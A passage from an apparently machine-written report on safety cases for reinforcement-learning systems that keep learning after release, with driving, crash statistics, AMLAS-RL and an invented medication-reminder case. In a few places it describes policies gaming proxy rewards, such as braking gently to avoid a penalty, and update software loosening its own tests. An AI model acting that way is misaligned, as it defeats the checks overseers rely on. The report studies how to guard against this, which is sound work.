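The safety driver could also delete an attempt that ended for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, such as another vehicle arriving. Otherwise, the system might have learned to avoid whatever it was doing when that vehicle appeared. Any system that learns from takeovers needs a similar record of why the person intervened. Such a system also depends on the person's judgement, because a driver who reacts late lets the car collect reward for dangerous driving.

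Kendall and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rarer. They also warn that a car rewarded for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic.

Commercial developers generally retrain the model centrally on recordings from the fleet (the second update arrangement) instead of letting each car change its own policy. Engineers use takeovers to find recordings they should review, and can estimate in a simulator what would have happened without the takeover. In a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, Waymo counted 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which occurred only in such simulations.

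### What the evidence says about crashes

The headline results from Lyft and DiDi measure rides, ratings and income, not road safety. A better match might reduce crashes by shortening the drive to each pickup, or increase them by keeping tired drivers busy. The Interstate 24 team counted crashes, and it claims in its abstract that the signs reduced the crash rate by 26%. It compared the year before the signs came into use in June 2023 with the year after.

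| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While they showed the normal maximum, or would have | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier incident | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% seems to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. If crashes near reduced limits would otherwise have risen as much as other crashes, the reduction is about 24%. Treating the crashes as independent events gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 40%. Total crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

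Secondary crashes fell by half, which is the most encouraging result and too large a drop to attribute to chance alone. However, the learned policy controlled the signs for only about 15 weeks of the second year. The rule-based system ran them for the rest, so these figures are evidence about variable speed limits in general and cannot show whether learning made the road safer.

Crashes are also too rare for a system to learn from directly. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the recent US average, a fleet drives about 83 million miles for each death. At 30 miles per hour and ten decisions a second, the system would make roughly 100 billion decisions for each death it could learn from. Even showing that a fixed policy is no deadlier than average takes about 250 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week would need almost five years, and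 a policy that changed during that time would raise the pooling problem described earlier. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that billions of kilometres of road tests would be needed for the desired confidence in an automated driving system.

Developers therefore use substitute measures, which record dangerous moments that happen far more often:

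- *Time to collision* is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car doing 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind one doing 10, has three seconds.
- *Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a cyclist clears a crossing one second before a car arrives, the value is one second.
- Hard braking, sudden swerves and takeovers are easier to record but more ambiguous, because each may be the right response to somebody else's mistake.

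Measures such as near-crashes and time to collision predict crashes only moderately well. In the early 2000s, Virginia Tech recorded about a year of everyday driving in 100 cars, with 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues found in 2010 that crashes and near-crashes tended to rise together, but that estimates based on near-crashes understated how much some behaviours increase the risk of a crash. The relationship also varies with the type of crash. Time to collision suits rear-end crashes, for example, but is of little use for a car that drifts off an empty road.

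A measure such as hard braking may predict collisions less well once a system learns from it. Human drivers brake hard mostly when they have to, so their hard braking is a sign of danger. A car that loses reward for hard braking may learn to brake gently even when a child steps into the road. A developer can train on one measure and judge the policy by others, such as post-encroachment times, and by having a person review every collision.

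## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid through updates

A safety case connects each piece of evidence, such as trial results, logs or alarms, to the statement it supports. The evidence alone is not enough to decide whether to release a system. The connections let a reviewer see which statements fail if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. When a system keeps learning, the team has to check after every update which connections still hold.

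### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, and an *argument* as the rule that links the evidence to the claim. A safety case also needs a *context*, which states the system, users and conditions it covers, and *assumptions*, which the team relies on without proof.

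Suppose a developer claims that a reminder app never wakes patients at night. The context is version 3 of the app, used by adults in one country. The evidence is a log of 500,000 reminders, none sent between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The argument is that the same software will schedule future reminders, so the log is a good guide to them. The developer also assumes that the server knows each patient's time zone. If a patient flies to another continent, the claim may be false even though the log is still accurate, and a reviewer who saw only the log would miss this.

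### AMLAS-RL and its simulated vehicle

AMLAS is a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component during development, instead of writing it afterwards. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending long in zones that could damage its cargo. The method has six stages:

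1. *Scope.* The team describes the system and its surroundings and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must arrive with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
2. *Requirements for the learned component.* The team translates the system's requirements into requirements for the policy. Here they are the same, because the policy controls the whole vehicle.
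3. *Data.* The team writes plans for training and internal testing. A separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers cannot see. If training uses a simulator, it must match the real dynamics and cover the conditions the vehicle will meet.
4. *Learning.* The developers design the reward, train the policy and run the internal tests.
5. *Verification.* The separate team looks for situations in which the policy fails.
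6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log the sequence of events before each failure.

Each stage produces part of the argument along with its evidence. A failure sends the team back to an earlier stage.

| Test | Missions | Arrived with energy left | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, random positions | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
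| Verifiers, random positions | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, starting near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Formal model built from further missions | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy passed every test except the one that started it near the obstacle, where it missed the requirements for arrivals and unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues therefore sent it back to the data stage and never deployed the vehicle. The average over random missions had hidden the problem, which is a good reason to have a separate team choose difficult cases.

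Even the passes are weaker evidence than they look. With 500 missions, an observed arrival rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate as low as 56.5%. If the true rate is 60.8%, the team would need roughly 10,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%, which is feasible in a simulator. The average time in unsafe zones also can't show whether each mission stayed within its limit. If four missions out of five spend 5 timesteps there and the fifth spends 60, the average is only 16.

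Two of the printed formulas contradict the text. The reward formula would give the vehicle 10 extra points for a collision, and the formal check appears to swap the codes for colliding and arriving. The results suggest these are misprints. In a real safety case, though, a proof covers only the formula, so somebody has to check that the formula matches the text.

AMLAS-RL does not cover learning that continues after release. It allows for fine-tuning on a physical vehicle as part of training, but the verification team then examines one finished policy, and the results apply only to that version. The example ran entirely in simulation, and Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat it with a physical robot.

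### Dynamic safety cases

A *dynamic safety case* links its claims to monitoring data, so that evidence from live use can strengthen or weaken them. A *defeater* is an observation or objection that undermines a claim or its evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording which claim a defeater affects, why it matters, what triggers it, who reviews it and how the team will respond. Filling in the form before release makes it harder to explain away a bad result later.

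UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses *safety performance indicators*. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim, and a measurement that breaks the threshold counts against the claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn these indicators into a running measure of confidence. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

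- belief = successes / (successes + failures + 2)
- disbelief = failures / (successes + failures + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (successes + failures + 2)

Nine successes and one failure give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The paper's example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. The researchers then add some uncertainty back in case the test data were poor.

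During a simulated drive, the monitor records a violation whenever the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones. Periods without violations gradually raise confidence in the detector, and a violation immediately shifts some belief to disbelief. Simple counting would react far too slowly, because after 10,000 successes, one failure would lower belief by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

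An important practical limit is that the method relies on the simulator's record of where every cone is. A car on a real road has no record of the cones it has missed, just as a pill-bottle sensor cannot detect whether someone took two tablets. If the monitor cannot detect a harm, weeks with no detected harm will raise confidence while the harm continues. Confidence built up under one policy should also fall when another replaces it. Herd and Heinemann suggest giving less weight to stale evidence for indicators that the team updates rarely, and the same idea would suit a policy update.

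*CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors usually report only whether the system broke a limit, and do not estimate how the probability of failure has changed. Knowing that a limit was broken is enough to switch a system off, but not to decide how much of the safety case's evidence an update has made obsolete.

### What to renew after an update

Papers from 2026 propose sensible procedures for renewing a safety case, but few test one on a system that keeps learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a review of safety research on models that predict the consequences of actions, uses the term *assurance renewal* for deciding whether an earlier safety claim can still apply to a changed system. Renewal involves tracing which evidence depended on the part that changed. For example, a new prediction model can invalidate the margins of a safety filter that uses its predictions.

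The update then has to pass a fixed set of test scenarios. After that, it runs in the background or on a small scale. If it shows signs of trouble, the team freezes learning, restores the old version or narrows the system's use. Wang and colleagues report that direct evidence on automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems of this kind "remains sparse".

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid repeating all the assurance work when a component is replaced. If the new component still provides the guarantees that the rest of the system relies on, the team would recheck only that component and the evidence that depends on it. This would save a lot of work, but the paper is a research agenda and does not test the idea.

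An update can also stop the safeguards around a policy from working properly. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing the new policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback. The reminder app's alarm, for example, goes off when the rate of on-time doses falls well below the model's prediction. If the rate has slipped from 70% to 62% and the retrained model predicts 62%, the alarm won't go off. The team needs a second alarm that compares the rate with a fixed baseline.

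*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that the software performing updates must not be able to loosen the test those updates have to pass. It also warns that a net gain can hide new failures in cases the old version handled correctly. If a new policy helps 50 patients whom the old one failed, but fails 30 whom the old one helped, the net result is still a gain of 20.

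Lee and colleagues provide a reusable safety-case claim for updates: "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." They support it with a verified change procedure, a comparison with the previous version, live indicators within set limits, and a record of who approved the release. The comparison requires only that there is no statistically significant decline, which is too weak for a small service. For example, if the share of patients taking tablets on time fell from 80% to 74%, a test with 200 patients on each version would miss the decline about 70% of the time. It would be safer to require evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. The paper's case study, on evaluating government tenders, uses a different pattern, so it does not test the one for updates.

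A mathematical guarantee would be stronger. *SafeAdapt* (2026) aims to certify that a reinforcement-learning policy stays safe on an earlier task while it learns a new one, but the method needs a rule that labels what is unsafe. For many health apps, nobody can write that rule in advance because the team is still trying to find out which actions are safe for a given patient.

### Re-approve the system or approve the update process?

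Under periodic re-approval, an outside body examines the current system at fixed intervals and after major changes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) takes this approach for the US Department of Defense. It treats retraining as a modification that the team has to manage, and also requires reassessment when someone discovers an unexpected risk. These reviews can catch slow changes that no single update revealed, such as an ageing patient population or staff who have stopped reading alerts.

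An annual review of an app that updates every Sunday examines one policy in 52, and that policy is out of date within a week. But *White paper* (2026), a document on transferring civilian research to defence, argues that a system cannot keep up with weekly updates if each one requires certification from scratch.

Reviewers can approve the learning procedure, its limits and its acceptance tests rather than each update, as they do under legal change control plans. Engineers can then install a correction without waiting months for a review.

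A sound process can still produce a policy that the original evidence does not cover. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that authentic, unexpired evidence may no longer apply once the system has learned. The paper makes an exception for evidence that was meant from the start to cover that kind of change. A team that wants process approval therefore has to test the process on many possible policies, including bad ones. An acceptance test that rejects 60 out of 60 deliberately bad policies could still miss up to 5% of similar ones.

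For low-risk actions with firm limits, approving the update process seems better than approving each version, with a yearly review of whether the process still works. Limits on drug doses can rarely exclude every dangerous policy, so a person should approve each version of a system that sets them.

### A safety case for a medication reminder

The following case is invented. It uses the blood-pressure app from earlier sections, which picks one of twelve messages and a time within a two-hour window, and updates its policy every Sunday. Assume that it has 3,000 patients, each taking one tablet a day. The top claim is:

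*Learned reminders are acceptably safe for adults who take one blood-pressure tablet a day at a time their pharmacist has set.*

The safety case has to define "acceptably safe", which here means that patients take at least as many doses on time as they would with fixed-time reminders, and that no more than one reminder in 10,000 leads to a double dose. The one-in-10,000 limit is a placeholder, and a doctor and a pharmacist would have to set the real one.

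| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every message is acceptable at any time in the window | A doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each combination; 100 patients explained in their own words what each message asked them to do | More than one double dose per 10,000 reminders, for any message or part of the window |
| No policy can act outside these limits | Engineers made test policies propose night-time reminders, a thirteenth message and another patient's message; the software blocked them all | One forbidden reminder reaches a phone |
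| Patients take at least as many doses on time as with fixed-time reminders | An off-policy estimate before release, then a live comparison with patients who stay on fixed times | The whole confidence sequence for the difference lies below zero, overall or among people over 75 |
| Staff learn of harm quickly, and fixed-time reminders take over when the software fails | Drills with planted reports and disconnected servers; monthly calls to a random sample of patients | Staff first hear of a double dose from a hospital |
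| The Sunday update installs only policies that pass every check | The acceptance test rejected 60 deliberately bad policies | A policy that should have failed reaches patients |

The argument relies most on the review of messages and times and on the software that enforces the limits, because neither depends on what the policy has learned. With both in place, even a bad policy can only choose a poor reminder from an acceptable set. A poor choice can still cause missed doses, which the live comparison should detect. The comparison has to run as long as the policy does, because the review covered only single reminders, not how people react after months of them.

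The case also assumes that patients take each tablet straight from the bottle. Some people fill a weekly pill organiser instead. The sensor would then record one opening and six missed doses each week, and the app would remind them about tablets they had already taken. Pharmacy staff should ask about organisers at enrolment and exclude patients who use one, because the evidence on double doses does not apply to them.

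### One Sunday update

After 26 weeks, the app has sent about 500,000 reminders. The next update changes the policy but not the messages, sensors or surrounding software.

| Evidence | After the update | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Review of messages and times | Survives if the mix of actions stays similar | Software checks the mix; the pharmacist decides if it has changed |
| Tests of the limits | Survive, but software reruns them with the new policy | Software may reject the policy but not waive a failure |
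| Off-policy estimate | Repeat on data that played no part in training | Software, using a margin set beforehand |
| Live comparison | Earlier results describe earlier policies; start a new record as well as the long-term one | Statistician |
| Drills for harm reports | Survive while staff and procedures stay the same | Duty pharmacist |
| Fallback test and alarm thresholds | Repeat with the new policy | Engineer on call |
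| The 60 bad policies | Survive unless someone changes the acceptance test or its data | Safety lead, who does not report to the product manager |

Now suppose the new policy passes the off-policy test because it has learned that late reminders work well. It would send about 6,000 reminders a week in the last half-hour of the window. Earlier policies sent only 2,000 in that half-hour over all 26 weeks, with no known double doses. That record is compatible with a rate of one double dose per 667 reminders, which would mean about nine a week under the new policy. Late reminders may also be more dangerous than early ones, because the patient is more likely to have already taken the tablet without the sensor recording it.

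The software should therefore alert the pharmacist and keep the old policy in place until the pharmacist decides, even though the update improves the reward. The pharmacist could reject the update, or allow 2,000 late reminders a week and have staff call a sample of the patients who receive them. At that rate, it would take 15 weeks without a double dose to support the limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Questions for an independent assessor

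*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists what a safety case should contain, including a clear definition of the system, an estimate of the remaining risk, the events that trigger a reassessment, and the conditions under which the case stops being valid. An assessor of a learning system should also ask about the update process.

| Question | Answer that should stop release |
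|---|---|
| Which policies, patients and conditions does this case cover? | The team cannot say which policy a given patient has today. |
| What would defeat each claim, and who is looking for it? | "Nothing would", or nobody collects the data. |
| Which evidence comes from the current policy? | The team pools all versions without checking whether they chose similar actions. |
| Can the update software change its own tests, limits or reward? | Yes. |
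| Which bad policies has the acceptance test rejected? | None, and nobody has tried it on any. |
| Which groups and actions have too little data to reveal a serious harm? | The team has only looked at averages. |
| How much risk remains, and who accepted it? | There is no estimate, or only the product manager accepted it. |
| Which changes require a new assessment? | The team will decide when they happen. |
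| Who can stop the system tonight, and when did they last practise? | Nobody is on call, or the team has never rehearsed it. |
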